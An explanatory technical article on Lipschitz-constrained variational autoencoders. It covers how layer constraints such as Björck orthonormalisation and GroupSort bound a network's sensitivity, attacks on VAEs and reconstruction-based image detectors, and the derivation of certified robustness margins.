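# Reconstruction Quality and Adversarial Robustness in Lipschitz-Constrained Generative Models

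## What is traded against what in a Lipschitz-constrained autoencoder?

Designers of Lipschitz-constrained autoencoders accept lower-quality reconstructions so that small, deliberate alterations of an input cannot ruin the output. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses an input, such as an image, into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the input from that list. Before training, the designers fix a number called the Lipschitz constant, and when the input changes, the output can change by no more than that number times the change in the input.

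Most of the theory concerns the variational autoencoder (VAE), whose codes are partly random. In *Certifiably Robust Variational Autoencoders*, Barrett, Camuto and colleagues (2022) gave the first method for training a VAE whose resistance to attack can be proved from constants chosen in advance. They call this model a Lipschitz-VAE.

### The variational autoencoder

An autoencoder consists of an encoder, which maps an input x to a code z, and a decoder, which maps z to an output that should resemble x. The code is much shorter than the input. *Adversarial Images for Variational Autoencoders* (Tabacof, Tavares and Valle, 2016) used codes of 20 numbers for MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digit images of 784 pixels each.

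A VAE adds a random step between the encoder and the decoder. For each coordinate of the code, the encoder outputs a mean μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x), which together define a Gaussian distribution. The model samples a code z = μ(x) + σ(x)·η from this distribution, where η is standard Gaussian noise and multiplication is coordinate-wise. The decoder then maps z to the reconstruction g(z). Because the model draws a new η on every pass, the same image yields slightly different reconstructions. The norm ‖σ‖, the square root of the sum of the squared standard deviations, measures the overall size of the encoder noise.

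Training adjusts both networks to maximise the following quantity, averaged over the training data:

E[log p(x | z)] − KL( q(z | x) ‖ p(z) )

Here q(z | x) is the Gaussian that the encoder produces for x, and E is the average over codes drawn from it. The term p(x | z) is the probability that the decoder assigns to the original input given the code z. The prior, p(z), is a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in every coordinate.

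The first term is the reconstruction likelihood, which is higher when the reconstruction is more faithful. If the decoder treats pixel errors as Gaussian noise of a fixed size, log p(x | z) equals a constant minus a multiple of the squared distance between x and g(z), so raising the likelihood reduces the squared error. Barrett and colleagues instead used the continuous Bernoulli distribution, which suits pixel values between 0 and 1, so their likelihood figures do not convert directly into squared errors.

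The second term is a penalty, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another and is zero only when the two are identical. For a single coordinate with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it equals ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²). The penalty is zero when the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. Moving the mean to 2 raises it to 2, and shrinking the standard deviation to 0.1 while the mean stays at 0 raises it to about 1.8. The penalty thus draws codes towards the origin and keeps them noisy. The likelihood term has the opposite effect, because the decoder can tell inputs apart more easily when their codes are far apart and have little noise. If the codes stay near the prior, a user can also generate a new image by decoding a random z drawn from the prior.

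### The Lipschitz constant

The Lipschitz constant of a function f is the smallest number M for which

‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖ ≤ M ‖x₁ − x₂‖

holds for every pair of inputs, with the bars standing for Euclidean length. The function f(x) = 3x, for example, sends two inputs that lie 0.2 apart to outputs 0.6 apart, so its constant is 3. The constant is a worst-case figure. A function that is flat almost everywhere and steep in one small region has a large constant because of that region alone.

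As Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) explain in their tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking*, the Lipschitz constant of a chain of functions is at most the product of the individual functions' constants. A designer can therefore limit a deep network's constant by limiting the constant of each layer.

Barrett and colleagues write a, b and c for the Lipschitz constants of a VAE's decoder, encoder mean and encoder standard deviation, and M for their shared value when all three are equal. If someone alters an input by δ, the mean of the code moves by at most b‖δ‖. The decoder stretches that movement by at most a, so the decoded mean moves by at most ab‖δ‖. With a and b both equal to 5, an alteration of length 0.1 can shift the decoded mean by at most 2.5. Sampling adds noise to this shift, and c limits how much the alteration can change that noise.

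The product is only an upper bound, and it can be loose. If one function doubles horizontal distances and halves vertical ones, and the next does the reverse, each has constant 2 and the product is 4. Yet together they leave every point where it was, so the true constant is 1. Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026) note in *LiST*, a paper on classifiers, that computing the exact constant of a neural network is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient general method is known. Designers therefore work with the product.

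Brau and colleagues point out that every feed-forward network made of standard layers, except attention layers, has a finite Lipschitz constant. After ordinary training, however, its value is unknown, and multiplying the layers' constants usually gives a bound too large to be useful. The designers of a Lipschitz-VAE know a bound before training starts because they build the limit into each layer.

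### Two ways to attack a VAE

An attacker uses optimisation to choose a perturbation δ and adds it to an input. Researchers usually assume that the attacker has the network's weights and can compute how the output responds to each pixel. The attack budget, written B below, is the largest perturbation the attacker may add. *Adversarial examples for generative models* (Kos, Fischer and Song, 2017) describes a setting in which such an attack would benefit the attacker. A sender compresses an image into its code and transmits the code, and the receiver's decoder then produces a different image that the attacker chose.

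In a latent space attack the attacker picks a target input x_t and tries to give the perturbed input the same code as the target:

minimise KL( q(z | x + δ) ‖ q(z | x_t) ) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ B

Tabacof and colleagues first tried to steer the output itself towards the target image, but this only blurred it. Targeting the code worked better because everything the decoder receives passes through it. In the usual demonstration, the input is a handwritten 7 and the target is a handwritten 2. Barrett and colleagues ran this attack on a standard VAE and on a Lipschitz-VAE with constants of 5. Both models' reconstructions looked more like a 2 as the budget increased, but at any given budget the Lipschitz-VAE's output resembled a 2 less. This comparison uses a few representative images, which illustrate the effect but don't measure it.

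The maximum damage attack has no target. Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the Robustness of Variational Autoencoders*, introduced it, and Barrett and colleagues use it in this form:

maximise ‖g(z_δ) − g(z)‖ subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ B

where z_δ is a code drawn for the perturbed input and z is a code drawn for the original. The attacker wants the reconstruction to end up as far as possible from where it would have been, whether the result looks like another digit or like nothing at all. That makes the attack the natural tool for measuring robustness, since a model could resist one particular target and still collapse in some other direction. Camuto and colleagues also looked at where the damage comes from. They attacked 25 images per model on three image collections, passing the perturbation to the encoder's mean, to its standard deviation, or to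 both. Most of the damage came through the mean.

Tabacof and colleagues found VAEs harder to attack than classifiers. For each of 25 pairs of original and target images, they ran the latent space attack at 100 settings of the balance between small distortion and close resemblance to the target. Distortions of the size that mislead classifiers left the reconstructions almost unchanged. With larger distortions, the resemblance to the target grew roughly in proportion to the distortion, then levelled off once the perturbed input's code matched the target's. Because there was no sudden jump, they had no obvious point at which to call the attack a success.

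### Robustness when the output always moves

Brau and colleagues define a classifier as robust at an input if every input within a stated distance receives the same label. Because a label either changes or stays the same, the distance to the nearest input with a different label measures how secure the prediction is.

Camuto and colleagues explain that that definition fails for a VAE for two reasons. Reconstructions are continuous, so practically any change to the input changes the output, and requiring an identical output would rule out every model. The output is also random, so two passes over the same unperturbed image give different reconstructions.

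Camuto and colleagues therefore ask whether the output stays close enough, often enough. In the notation of Barrett and colleagues, a model f is (r, ε)-robust to a perturbation δ of an input x if

P[ ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ ≤ r ] > ε

The radius r is how far the user will tolerate a reconstruction moving, and ε is the probability with which it must stay within that radius. A smaller r or a larger ε makes the requirement stricter. Camuto and colleagues began with ε = 0.5, so that a reconstruction had to land inside the radius more often than outside, and noted that any other probability would work. They measured distance from the reconstruction of the mean code, which is fixed. Barrett and colleagues measure the distance between two random reconstructions, so noise enters twice.

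In their main comparison on MNIST, Barrett and colleagues set r = 8, ε = 0.5 and ‖σ‖ = 0.1. The tolerance r is generous, since flipping 64 of the 784 pixels from black to white produces a Euclidean distance of 8. Encoder noise uses up little of it. With a decoder constant of 5, the root-mean-square distance between two reconstructions of the same unaltered digit is at most 5 × √2 × 0.1, or about 0.7. Setting ε = 0.5 is also lenient. A perturbation that doesn't count as an attack may still push the reconstruction beyond the tolerance on nearly half of all passes, and an attacker who can submit the same input ten times would then almost certainly succeed at least once. A user facing that kind of attacker needs a much higher ε.

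A model has robustness margin R at an input if it is (r, ε)-robust there to every perturbation δ with ‖δ‖ < R. With r = 8 and ε = 0.5, a margin of 3 means no perturbation shorter than 3 can push the reconstruction more than 8 away on half or more of the passes. Margins of different models are comparable only if r and ε are the same.

The definition of robustness compares one reconstruction with another, not with the original input. A decoder that produced the same grey square for every code would therefore have an unlimited robustness margin at every input, even though its reconstructions would be useless. Reconstruction quality has to be measured separately, using the reconstruction likelihood.

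### Certified and estimated margins

Nobody can check every possible perturbation of an image, so researchers can't find the true margin exactly and instead estimate it from below and above. A certified margin is a proven lower bound. It may be far smaller than the true margin, but no present or future attack can succeed within it if the proof's assumptions hold. Barrett and colleagues wanted this guarantee because defences for other types of model had looked strong in tests and later failed against better attacks. Camuto and colleagues had already derived a formula for the margin, but it relies on a linear approximation of the encoder near the input and requires measurements of the trained network.

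Barrett and colleagues estimate the margin by attacking the model, using a procedure from Camuto and colleagues. The procedure starts with a large budget and runs several maximum damage attacks from random starting points. For each perturbation found, it draws many pairs of reconstructions and calculates the share that lie within r of each other. If that share exceeds ε for every attack, the current budget becomes the estimate. Otherwise, the procedure lowers the budget by a small step and starts again.

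Apart from the step size and sampling error, the estimated margin can only be too high, since a stronger attack might succeed where the ones tried failed. The true margin therefore lies between the certified and estimated margins. Chiron and colleagues describe the same kind of bounds for classifiers, whose accuracy under the worst possible attack lies between the certified accuracy and the accuracy under the attacks tried.

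How much the estimate overstates the margin depends on the quality of the attacks. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Roy and colleagues (2025) found in *Revealing Hidden Vulnerabilities in Autoencoders through Gradient Signal Restoration* that standard attacks on autoencoders often stop well short of the worst perturbation. An attack follows the gradient, which shows which change to the input does most harm. In some networks, certain layers shrink the gradient almost to nothing on its way back to the input, and the attack stalls. The researchers built an attack that also uses the gradient signal from intermediate layers. On NVAE, a deep VAE with many layers of codes, protected by a defence that corrects the code before decoding, the new attack caused up to 102 percent more distortion than the strongest earlier one. On an undefended β-VAE, a simpler model that differs from a plain VAE only in the weight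 on the KL penalty, it did about as well as the earlier attacks. Estimated margins are therefore likely to be more accurate for small networks than for deep ones, though neither is a guarantee.

### Who depends on stable reconstructions

VAEs are already used where a distorted output has consequences. *Support is All You Need for Certified VAE Training* (Xu, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of wireless networks, where a VAE-based system called FIRE estimates how a radio channel distorts a signal. FIRE improved the signal-to-noise ratio by more than 10 decibels (a factor of ten) over the best methods without machine learning, and other researchers have since shown practical attacks on VAEs in this role. Barrett and colleagues add that engineers have used VAEs to shield classifiers from attack, and that other software often takes a VAE's codes as its input. In both uses, an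 error in the autoencoder passes to the classifier or software that relies on it.

Many image generators work on compressed codes and use an autoencoder's decoder to turn the finished code into a picture. The same autoencoder tends to reconstruct such a picture more accurately than it reconstructs a photograph. Several detectors of AI-generated images rely only on this difference. They pass an image through the autoencoder and flag it as generated if the reconstruction error is low. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer, 2026) tested three of them, AEROBLADE, HFI and RDD, on 300 generated and 100 real images. Only the generated images were perturbed, to raise their reconstruction error until they scored like photographs. One attack pushed the image's code away from its original position,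 and the other increased the visible difference between the image and its reconstruction.

They scored the detectors by AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen generated image as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one, where guessing gives 0.5. The score generally fell to 0.5 or below once the attacker could change each colour value by 3 or 4 steps out of 255. The attacks still worked after JPEG compression and blurring, and a perturbation made for one generator's autoencoder also misled detectors that used another's. An optional part of RDD, which also runs the generator's denoising network, gave some resistance. It detected generated images better as the perturbation grew, mainly under the attack on the code. The samples were small, but Jiang, Yi and colleagues (2026) reported a similar result in *Fragile Reconstruction*, where changes of up to 8 steps drove the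 accuracy of three reconstruction-based detectors to nearly zero.

These budgets limit the change to each colour value, while the margins of Barrett and colleagues limit the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation. Changing every value by 3 steps produces a perturbation of length 10.4 in a 512 × 512 colour image and 0.33 in an MNIST digit.

A Lipschitz constraint could reduce the detectors' weakness. If an autoencoder without random sampling has overall Lipschitz constant L, a perturbation δ can change the Euclidean distance between an image and its reconstruction by at most (1 + L)‖δ‖, because the image moves by ‖δ‖ and the reconstruction by at most L‖δ‖. A small L would therefore limit how much an attacker could change that distance. The detectors use a learned measure of visual similarity instead of Euclidean distance, so this bound does not apply to them directly. The test also depends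 on the generator's own autoencoder, so the generator's makers would have to impose the constraint and accept its effect on their images. If the constraint also raised the error on unaltered generated images, it could narrow the gap in error between fakes and photographs that detection relies on.

Lowering a VAE's Lipschitz constants increases its robustness margin, the size of input perturbation below which an attacker cannot change the reconstruction much. It also lowers the reconstruction likelihood on unaltered inputs. Across the models that Barrett and colleagues trained, margin and likelihood were negatively correlated.

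## How is a network trained to have a chosen Lipschitz constant?

A fully connected network is a chain of layers, each of which multiplies its input by a weight matrix and then applies a fixed non-linear function, the activation. To build a Lipschitz-VAE, Barrett and colleagues give every weight matrix and every activation a Lipschitz constant of 1. They then multiply each layer's output by a number that brings the whole network up to the constant they want. Anil, Lucas and Grosse developed this method in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* (2018) for classifiers and for estimating distances between probability distributions.

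### Orthonormal weight matrices

A matrix stretches some directions more than others. The stretching factors are its singular values, and the largest is the matrix's Lipschitz constant. Barrett and colleagues set all of them to 1, which makes the matrix orthonormal. *Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks* (2019) states that an orthonormal matrix preserves the length of every input if it has at least as many outputs as inputs. The first matrix of a Lipschitz-VAE's decoder, which turns a code of 10 numbers into 512, therefore preserves all distances between codes. The last matrix of the encoder, which turns 512 numbers into 10, has to discard most directions and preserves lengths only in the rest.

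Ordinary training steps would soon spoil this property. Björck orthonormalisation, an algorithm from 1971, restores it by moving a matrix towards the nearest orthonormal one. The first-order version, which Barrett and colleagues use, repeats this update:

W ← W ( I + ½ (I − WᵀW) )

Here I is the identity matrix and Wᵀ is the transpose of W. The update keeps the singular vectors of W and changes each singular value s to s + ½s(1 − s²). For a 2 × 2 matrix with 0.8 and 0.1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, one step changes 0.8 to 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.944, and 0.1 to about 0.15. After three steps, the larger value is 0.99997 but the smaller is only 0.33. After nine steps, both are within 0.00001 of 1.

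Brau and colleagues note that the iteration converges if the designer first rescales the matrix so that no singular value exceeds 1. After this rescaling, no step can push a singular value above 1, as the formula shows. Stopping too early therefore still leaves a valid bound, but the matrix shrinks some directions more than necessary.

The update consists only of matrix products and sums, so the training algorithm can differentiate through it. The algorithm adjusts an unconstrained matrix, which the network orthonormalises on every forward pass before using it. Anil and colleagues found that about 15 iterations usually give a close approximation but take too much computation for wide layers, so they ran two or three per pass and raised the number to 15 or more at the end of training. Barrett and colleagues ran 3 iterations, then 50 for the final tuning. After training, the designer can store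 the orthonormalised matrices, so the network runs as fast as an ordinary one.

### Scaling up to the chosen constant

If every matrix and activation has a Lipschitz constant of 1, the whole network has a constant of at most 1. To raise this limit to M, Barrett and colleagues multiply the output of each of the L layers by M^(1/L). For M = 8 and three layers, the factor is 2. Two inputs 0.1 apart can then be at most 0.2 apart after the first layer, 0.4 after the second and 0.8 after the third, which is 8 times the original distance. A ten-layer network would need a factor of 1.23 per layer for the same limit.

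Barrett and colleagues use three separate networks of this kind for the encoder mean, encoder standard deviation and decoder, each with three layers and 512 units per hidden layer. The decoder and standard deviation networks end in a sigmoid, a function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. They count the sigmoid as having a constant of 1, but Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in their review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, prove that its exact constant is ¼ and correct earlier papers that gave 1. A decoder built as published with M = 8 therefore has a constant of at most 2. The guarantees of Barrett and colleagues remain true because they need only an upper limit, but they use a decoder constant four times larger than necessary. The encoder mean network has no final activation, so its nominal constant needs no such correction.

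### Why ReLU leaves part of the allowance unused

The usual activation in deep learning is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Its Lipschitz constant is 1, so it satisfies the constraint, but a ReLU network can rarely be as steep as its constant permits.

The steepness of a network at an input is the length of the gradient there, after it has passed backwards through all the layers. If every layer has constant 1, no layer can lengthen the gradient, so length lost at one layer cannot be regained at another. ReLU sets the gradient's component to zero at every unit whose value is negative. For example, if the gradient is (3, 4), with length 5, and the first unit's value is negative, the result is (0, 4), with length 4.

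Anil and colleagues proved a limit on networks in which every weight matrix has a largest singular value of at most 1, and every activation acts on one unit at a time, never decreases and has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. If the gradient of such a network has length 1 almost everywhere, the network can compute only a linear function. These networks therefore cannot compute even the absolute value |x|, whose slope is 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero. The standard way to build |x| from ReLU is to send x to the pair (x, −x), apply ReLU to both and add the results. Each of the two matrices has a norm of √2, and dividing both by √2 to meet the constraint leaves ½|x|, with half the permitted slope.

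Anil and colleagues instead propose GroupSort, an activation that divides a layer's units into groups and sorts the values within each group. With groups of two, (3, −1, 0, 2) becomes (−1, 3, 0, 2). Sorting only rearranges the values, so the gradient keeps its length as it passes back through, but the activation is still non-linear because the rearrangement depends on the input. A network can compute |x| exactly by mapping x to (x, −x)/√2, sorting the pair so that the larger value comes first, and dividing the difference by √2. Both weight matrices in this computation have norm 1.

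The difference also appears in trained networks. Anil and colleagues trained a ReLU network and a GroupSort network on MNIST, both with orthonormal weights and limited to a Lipschitz constant of 10. The largest slope they observed in the ReLU network was closer to 8, while the GroupSort network came much nearer the limit. As they lowered the constant, more units in the ReLU networks stayed on, which preserved the gradient. In the worst case, about 10 percent of units were on for every training image and so added no non-linearity.

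In a harder test, Anil and colleagues trained three-layer networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1 to learn a cone of slope 1 over inputs of 512 numbers, where a perfect result scores 1. ReLU networks reached 0.46, and only 0.49 with seven layers. GroupSort reached 0.72 with groups of two and 1.00 when it sorted the whole layer as one group, although they say that networks of the latter kind are often harder to train.

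No proof yet shows that GroupSort networks can represent every function the Lipschitz constraint permits. Anil and colleagues proved that they can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output, but the proof limits the weights by a different norm from the one used in a Lipschitz-VAE. They left the Euclidean case open, though in practice they found no function that such networks failed to approximate. *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (2025) proves approximation results for residual networks, in which a layer adds a correction to its own input. Brau and colleagues point out that this makes ReLU viable again. In the simplest such layer, x − 2·ReLU(x) equals −|x|, which has the maximum slope the constraint allows on both sides of zero. They add that the general case of several outputs is still unresolved. An MNIST decoder has 784 outputs, so the architecture could cause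 some of its reconstruction error even when the Lipschitz constant would permit a better reconstruction.

### Other ways to control the constant

Designers had several other methods to choose from. The main ones, reviewed by Brau and colleagues and by Luo and colleagues, differ in whether the designer can rely on the resulting bound.

| Method | What happens during training | Does it guarantee a chosen bound? |
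|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty | The loss rises when the slope at sampled inputs departs from 1 | No |
| Spectral penalty | The loss rises with each matrix's largest singular value | No |
| Orthogonality penalty | The loss rises as WᵀW departs from the identity | No |
| Weight clipping | The algorithm cuts every weight to a fixed range | Only a loose one |
| Spectral normalisation | The network divides each matrix by its largest singular value | Yes, if it does not underestimate that value |
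| Björck iteration | The network moves each matrix towards the nearest orthonormal one | Yes, from a suitably scaled start |
| Cayley transform or matrix exponential | A formula turns free parameters into an orthogonal matrix | Yes |
| Manifold optimisation | The optimiser moves only from one orthogonal matrix to another | Yes |

Penalties encourage smoothness but do not guarantee it, because training balances them against the main objective and may produce a steeper network that performs better. A gradient penalty also measures the slope only at sampled inputs, while an attacker can choose any input. With any penalty, the designer learns the bound only after training.

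Penalties and constraints can be closely related. Brau and colleagues show that the first-order Björck update is exactly one step of gradient descent, with a particular step size, on the orthogonality penalty. *Parseval networks*, an early method, apply a few such steps after each weight update, which leaves the weights nearly orthogonal. Lipschitz-VAEs apply the update inside the network and run it to convergence at the end, which makes it possible to state a bound.

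Spectral normalisation takes less computation. It usually estimates the largest singular value by power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix and its transpose until the vector lines up with the direction of greatest stretch. Brau and colleagues warn that this estimate approaches the true value from below. If the estimate is 95 percent of the true value, dividing the matrix by it gives a constant of about 1.05 instead of 1, and three such layers together have a constant of up to about 1.17. A designer who wants a guarantee must compute the value accurately at the end or use a method that approaches it from above.

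The Cayley transform turns any square matrix θ into an orthogonal matrix without iteration. It forms A = θ − θᵀ and returns (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹. This requires a matrix inversion on each training pass, and Luo and colleagues note that the formula cannot produce orthogonal matrices that exactly reverse some direction. Manifold optimisation does not need a formula like this inside the network, but Brau and colleagues know of no version that works directly on convolutions, the layers that most image models use. For those layers, *Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks* extends Björck iteration, and other methods apply the Cayley transform separately to each spatial frequency. Barrett and colleagues used only fully connected layers.

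Even an exact method guarantees its bound only in exact arithmetic, and computers round numbers. Brau and colleagues describe an audit that found flaws an attacker could exploit in the software for one family of certified classifiers. The software could report that a model was robust at a given distance when attacks within that distance still fooled the model.

### The same constant at different costs

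Two methods can impose the same Lipschitz constant and still produce networks of very different quality. Anil and colleagues compared methods by using networks to estimate the Wasserstein distance between real images and the output of an image generator. This distance is the largest possible difference between a 1-Lipschitz function's average value on one set and its average on the other. Apart from sampling error, a network with a constant of 1 therefore cannot overestimate the distance, and a higher estimate means the network is closer to the best 1-Lipschitz function. On MNIST, with network size and the Lipschitz limit held fixed, ReLU with spectral normalisation gave an estimate of 0.95. Replacing spectral normalisation with Björck iteration raised the estimate to 1.40, and also replacing ReLU with GroupSort in groups of nine raised it to 2.31.

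Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) compared seven constraint methods on other tasks in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*. They trained 1,600 small networks to classify CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They also trained 800 transformers, the type of network behind language models, on the works of Shakespeare. For each method, they plotted the lowest loss at each Lipschitz bound. The optimiser made a large difference. With Muon, whose weight updates have a known maximum norm, weight decay and spectral normalisation reached a given loss at a lower bound than with the more common AdamW.

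Two of the CIFAR-10 networks each classified about 45 percent of images correctly, but their Lipschitz bounds differed by a factor of about 500. The bound was 7,618.8 for the network trained with AdamW and weight decay, and 15.2 for the one trained with Muon and a cap on large singular values. The network trained with Muon also kept more of its accuracy as the attack budget grew. Each bound is a product over layers, so the true constants may differ by less. The bounds also can't be compared directly with the constants of a Lipschitz-VAE, because Newhouse and colleagues measure distance by the root mean square of the entries. For a network with 3,072 inputs and 10 outputs, a bound of 15.2 in their units is about 0.87 in Euclidean distance.

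Their ranking of methods disagrees with that of Anil and colleagues. On CIFAR-10, spectral normalisation and two ways of capping the singular values came within 1 percentage point of the accuracy of their baseline, Muon with weight decay, while pushing all singular values towards 1 did not. The difference in tasks probably explains this. The best function for measuring a Wasserstein distance has slope 1 almost everywhere, and Anil and colleagues proved that using orthonormal matrices has no disadvantage for such functions. A classifier benefits from ignoring some directions, which is easier if some singular values can be small. A VAE's encoder presumably does too, since it has to discard detail that doesn't fit in the code. Barrett and colleagues trained their constrained models only with orthonormal matrices, so the losses in quality they measured reflect that method as well as the constants.

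The bound's effect on language model performance depended heavily on scale. On Shakespeare, a transformer with a bound below 2 reached a loss of 1.29, better than the 1.47 of a published baseline that may have been poorly tuned. Newhouse and colleagues then trained models with 145 million parameters on internet text. The baseline predicted 39.4 percent of the next tokens (words or parts of words) correctly, while a model with a bound of 10 predicted 21.2 percent. To match the baseline, they had to let the bound rise to 10^264 and use four times as much training text.

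A bound of 10^264 gives no useful protection, and it is also a poor guide to how the model behaves. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest value inside that model was 160, against 148,480 in the unconstrained baseline. The bound is so large because it compounds from layer to layer. Newhouse and colleagues found that it grows rapidly with depth unless they hold every weight matrix to norm 1. The bound cannot grow this way in a Lipschitz-VAE, because each of its networks has only three layers and its designers fix the total bound in advance.

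## Why does a smaller constant limit what an attacker can do?

A perturbation δ can shift the decoded mean by at most ab‖δ‖, where a and b are the Lipschitz constants of the decoder and the encoder mean. An attacker who wants to shift it by a distance r therefore needs a perturbation of length at least r/(ab). With r = 8 and both constants at 5, the minimum length is 0.32. With both constants at 10, a perturbation of length 0.08 may be enough.

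This argument is enough for an autoencoder without a random step. In a VAE, the encoder noise also moves the code, sometimes in the direction the attacker wants, so Barrett and colleagues prove a statement about probabilities instead.

### How far apart two codes can be

The proof compares one pass on the original input x with one pass on the perturbed input x + δ. Each pass draws its own noise, so the two codes, z and z_δ, are independent of each other. The decoder's constant links their distance to that of the reconstructions:

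‖g(z_δ) − g(z)‖ ≤ a ‖z_δ − z‖

Therefore, whenever the codes lie within r/a of each other, the reconstructions lie within r of each other. The reconstructions may also stay within r when the codes are further apart, for instance where the decoder is flat, but the proof does not use this. The remaining step is to bound how often the codes are more than r/a apart.

The difference between two independent Gaussian codes is itself Gaussian. Its mean is the shift that the attacker causes, μ(x + δ) − μ(x), and its variance in each coordinate is the sum of the two codes' variances. The average squared distance between the codes is therefore

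E‖z_δ − z‖² = ‖μ(x + δ) − μ(x)‖² + ‖σ(x + δ)‖² + ‖σ(x)‖²

The first term is at most b²‖δ‖². The attacker can also try to make the encoder noisier at the perturbed input, but the constant c limits this, since ‖σ(x + δ)‖ can exceed ‖σ(x)‖ by at most c‖δ‖. Barrett and colleagues bound the two noise terms together by (c‖δ‖ + 2‖σ(x)‖)². This bound can overestimate what the attacker can do. With no perturbation, it equals 4‖σ(x)‖², twice the actual sum of the noise terms.

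### Two bounds on the probability of failure

The distance between the codes follows a generalised chi-square distribution, which has no simple formula for its probabilities. Barrett and colleagues therefore bound the probability in two ways and keep the better result.

The first way uses Markov's inequality, which applies to any quantity that is never negative: the probability that it reaches a level t is at most its average divided by t. If the squared distance between two codes averages 0.5, for example, it can reach 2 at most a quarter of the time. Putting in the average from above and the level (r/a)² gives

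p₁ = a² ( b²‖δ‖² + (c‖δ‖ + 2‖σ(x)‖)² ) / r²

or 1 if this expression is larger than 1.

The second way separates the attacker's shift from the noise. The shift uses up at most b‖δ‖ of the permitted distance r/a, so the codes can end up too far apart only if the noise alone covers the remaining r/a − b‖δ‖. Dividing the noise in each coordinate by its standard deviation gives standard Gaussian numbers. The sum of their squares has an ordinary chi-square distribution with d degrees of freedom, where d is the length of the code. Large values of such a sum are extremely rare, and an inequality that Inglot published in 2010 puts a number on how rare:

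p₂ = C(d) · u^(d/2) · e^(−u/2) / (u − d + 2), where u = (r/a − b‖δ‖)² / (c‖δ‖ + 2‖σ(x)‖)²

and C(d) = (1/√π) exp(½(d − (d − 1) ln d)). The formula holds only if d is at least 2, b‖δ‖ is no more than r/a, and u is greater than d − 2. Otherwise p₂ is 1, which means that this route gives no guarantee.

Theorem 1 combines the two. For any input and any perturbation δ, the reconstruction moves by at most r with probability at least 1 − min(p₁, p₂).

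Which bound is better depends on the size of the perturbation. Barrett and colleagues illustrate this with a, b, c, r and d all equal to 5 and ‖σ‖ = 0.1. For a perturbation close to zero, Markov's inequality limits the failure probability to 0.04, and the chi-square bound limits it to about 0.00015. At a perturbation of 0.05, u drops to 2.8 and the chi-square bound no longer applies, but Markov's inequality still limits the failure probability to 0.27.

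The theorem assumes that the model samples a code every time it is used, even after training. Barrett and colleagues consider this reasonable where there are attackers, because the sampling may itself help protect software that relies on the VAE.

### From a probability to a margin

Theorem 1 applies to one perturbation at a time. A robustness margin has to cover every perturbation up to some length, and Lemma 2 provides one by finding the longest perturbation for which the failure probability is still no more than 1 − ε. For the Markov bound this means solving a quadratic equation in the length t:

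(b² + c²) t² + 4c‖σ(x)‖ t + 4‖σ(x)‖² = (1 − ε)(r/a)²

The larger solution is

m₁(x) = [ −4c‖σ(x)‖ + √( 16c²‖σ(x)‖² + 4(b² + c²)( (1 − ε)(r/a)² − 4‖σ(x)‖² ) ) ] / ( 2(b² + c²) )

The chi-square bound has no closed-form solution, so the corresponding length, m₂(x), has to be found numerically. The certified margin at x is the larger of m₁(x) and m₂(x), if at least one is positive.

The published formula in Lemma 2 has a misprint: the last term should contain 4‖σ(x)‖² instead of 4‖σ(x)‖. The quadratic equation in the appendix includes the square, but the solution printed below it does not. For r = 8, ε = 0.5, ‖σ‖ = 0.1 and all three constants at 5, the correct formula gives a margin of 0.139 and the misprinted one gives 0.114. With the constants at 10, the correct margin is 0.029, but the misprinted formula has no solution because it requires the square root of a negative number. The misprint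 understates the margin, which is safe, when ‖σ‖ is below 1, but would overstate it when ‖σ‖ is above 1.

### A margin known before training

Lemma 2 still depends on the input, because the encoder chooses a different σ(x) for each image. Theorem 3 removes this dependence by fixing the noise at a chosen value σ for all inputs. The constant c then drops out, and the Markov bound simplifies to

m₁ = √( (1 − ε)(r/a)² − 4‖σ‖² ) / b

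The chi-square margin m₂ again needs a numerical search, now with u = (r/a − b‖δ‖)² / (4‖σ‖²). The larger of the two margins is certified for every possible input, including images unlike any in the training data. The designer picks every number in it in advance.

Fixing the noise seems to do little harm to performance. Barrett and colleagues cite earlier work in which VAEs trained with fixed noise performed about as well as others, and they note that a designer can also fix it after training, since only the value in use matters. An upper limit on ‖σ(x)‖ would work equally well, but it must be tight. The sigmoid at the end of their standard deviation network keeps every coordinate below 1, which for a code of ten numbers only guarantees that ‖σ(x)‖ is below 3.16. With a decoder constant of 5, Markov's bound requires a value below 0.57.

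For r = 8, ε = 0.5, ‖σ‖ = 0.1 and a code of ten numbers, the formulas give these margins:

| Constant M (a = b = M) | Markov's inequality | Chi-square bound |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| 7 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

For the first entry, r/a is 8/5 = 1.6, its square is 2.56, and half of that is 1.28. Subtracting 4 × 0.01 leaves 1.24, whose square root is 1.11, and dividing that by 5 gives 0.22. Markov's inequality gives the larger margin in all three rows, so its figures are the certified margins.

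Doubling the constant from 5 to 10 divides the margin by slightly more than four. The reason is easier to see if the formula is rearranged:

m₁ = √( (1 − ε) r² − 4a²‖σ‖² ) / (ab)

When the noise is small, the numerator hardly changes and the margin falls as 1/(ab), or as one over the square of the constant if a and b are equal. The noise term in the numerator grows with a until it equals the tolerance and the guaranteed margin is zero. With these settings, that happens when a is about 28 using Markov's bound and about 12 using the chi-square bound. Above these values, the decoder could magnify the encoder noise so much that the proof can't rule out failure even for an unaltered image.

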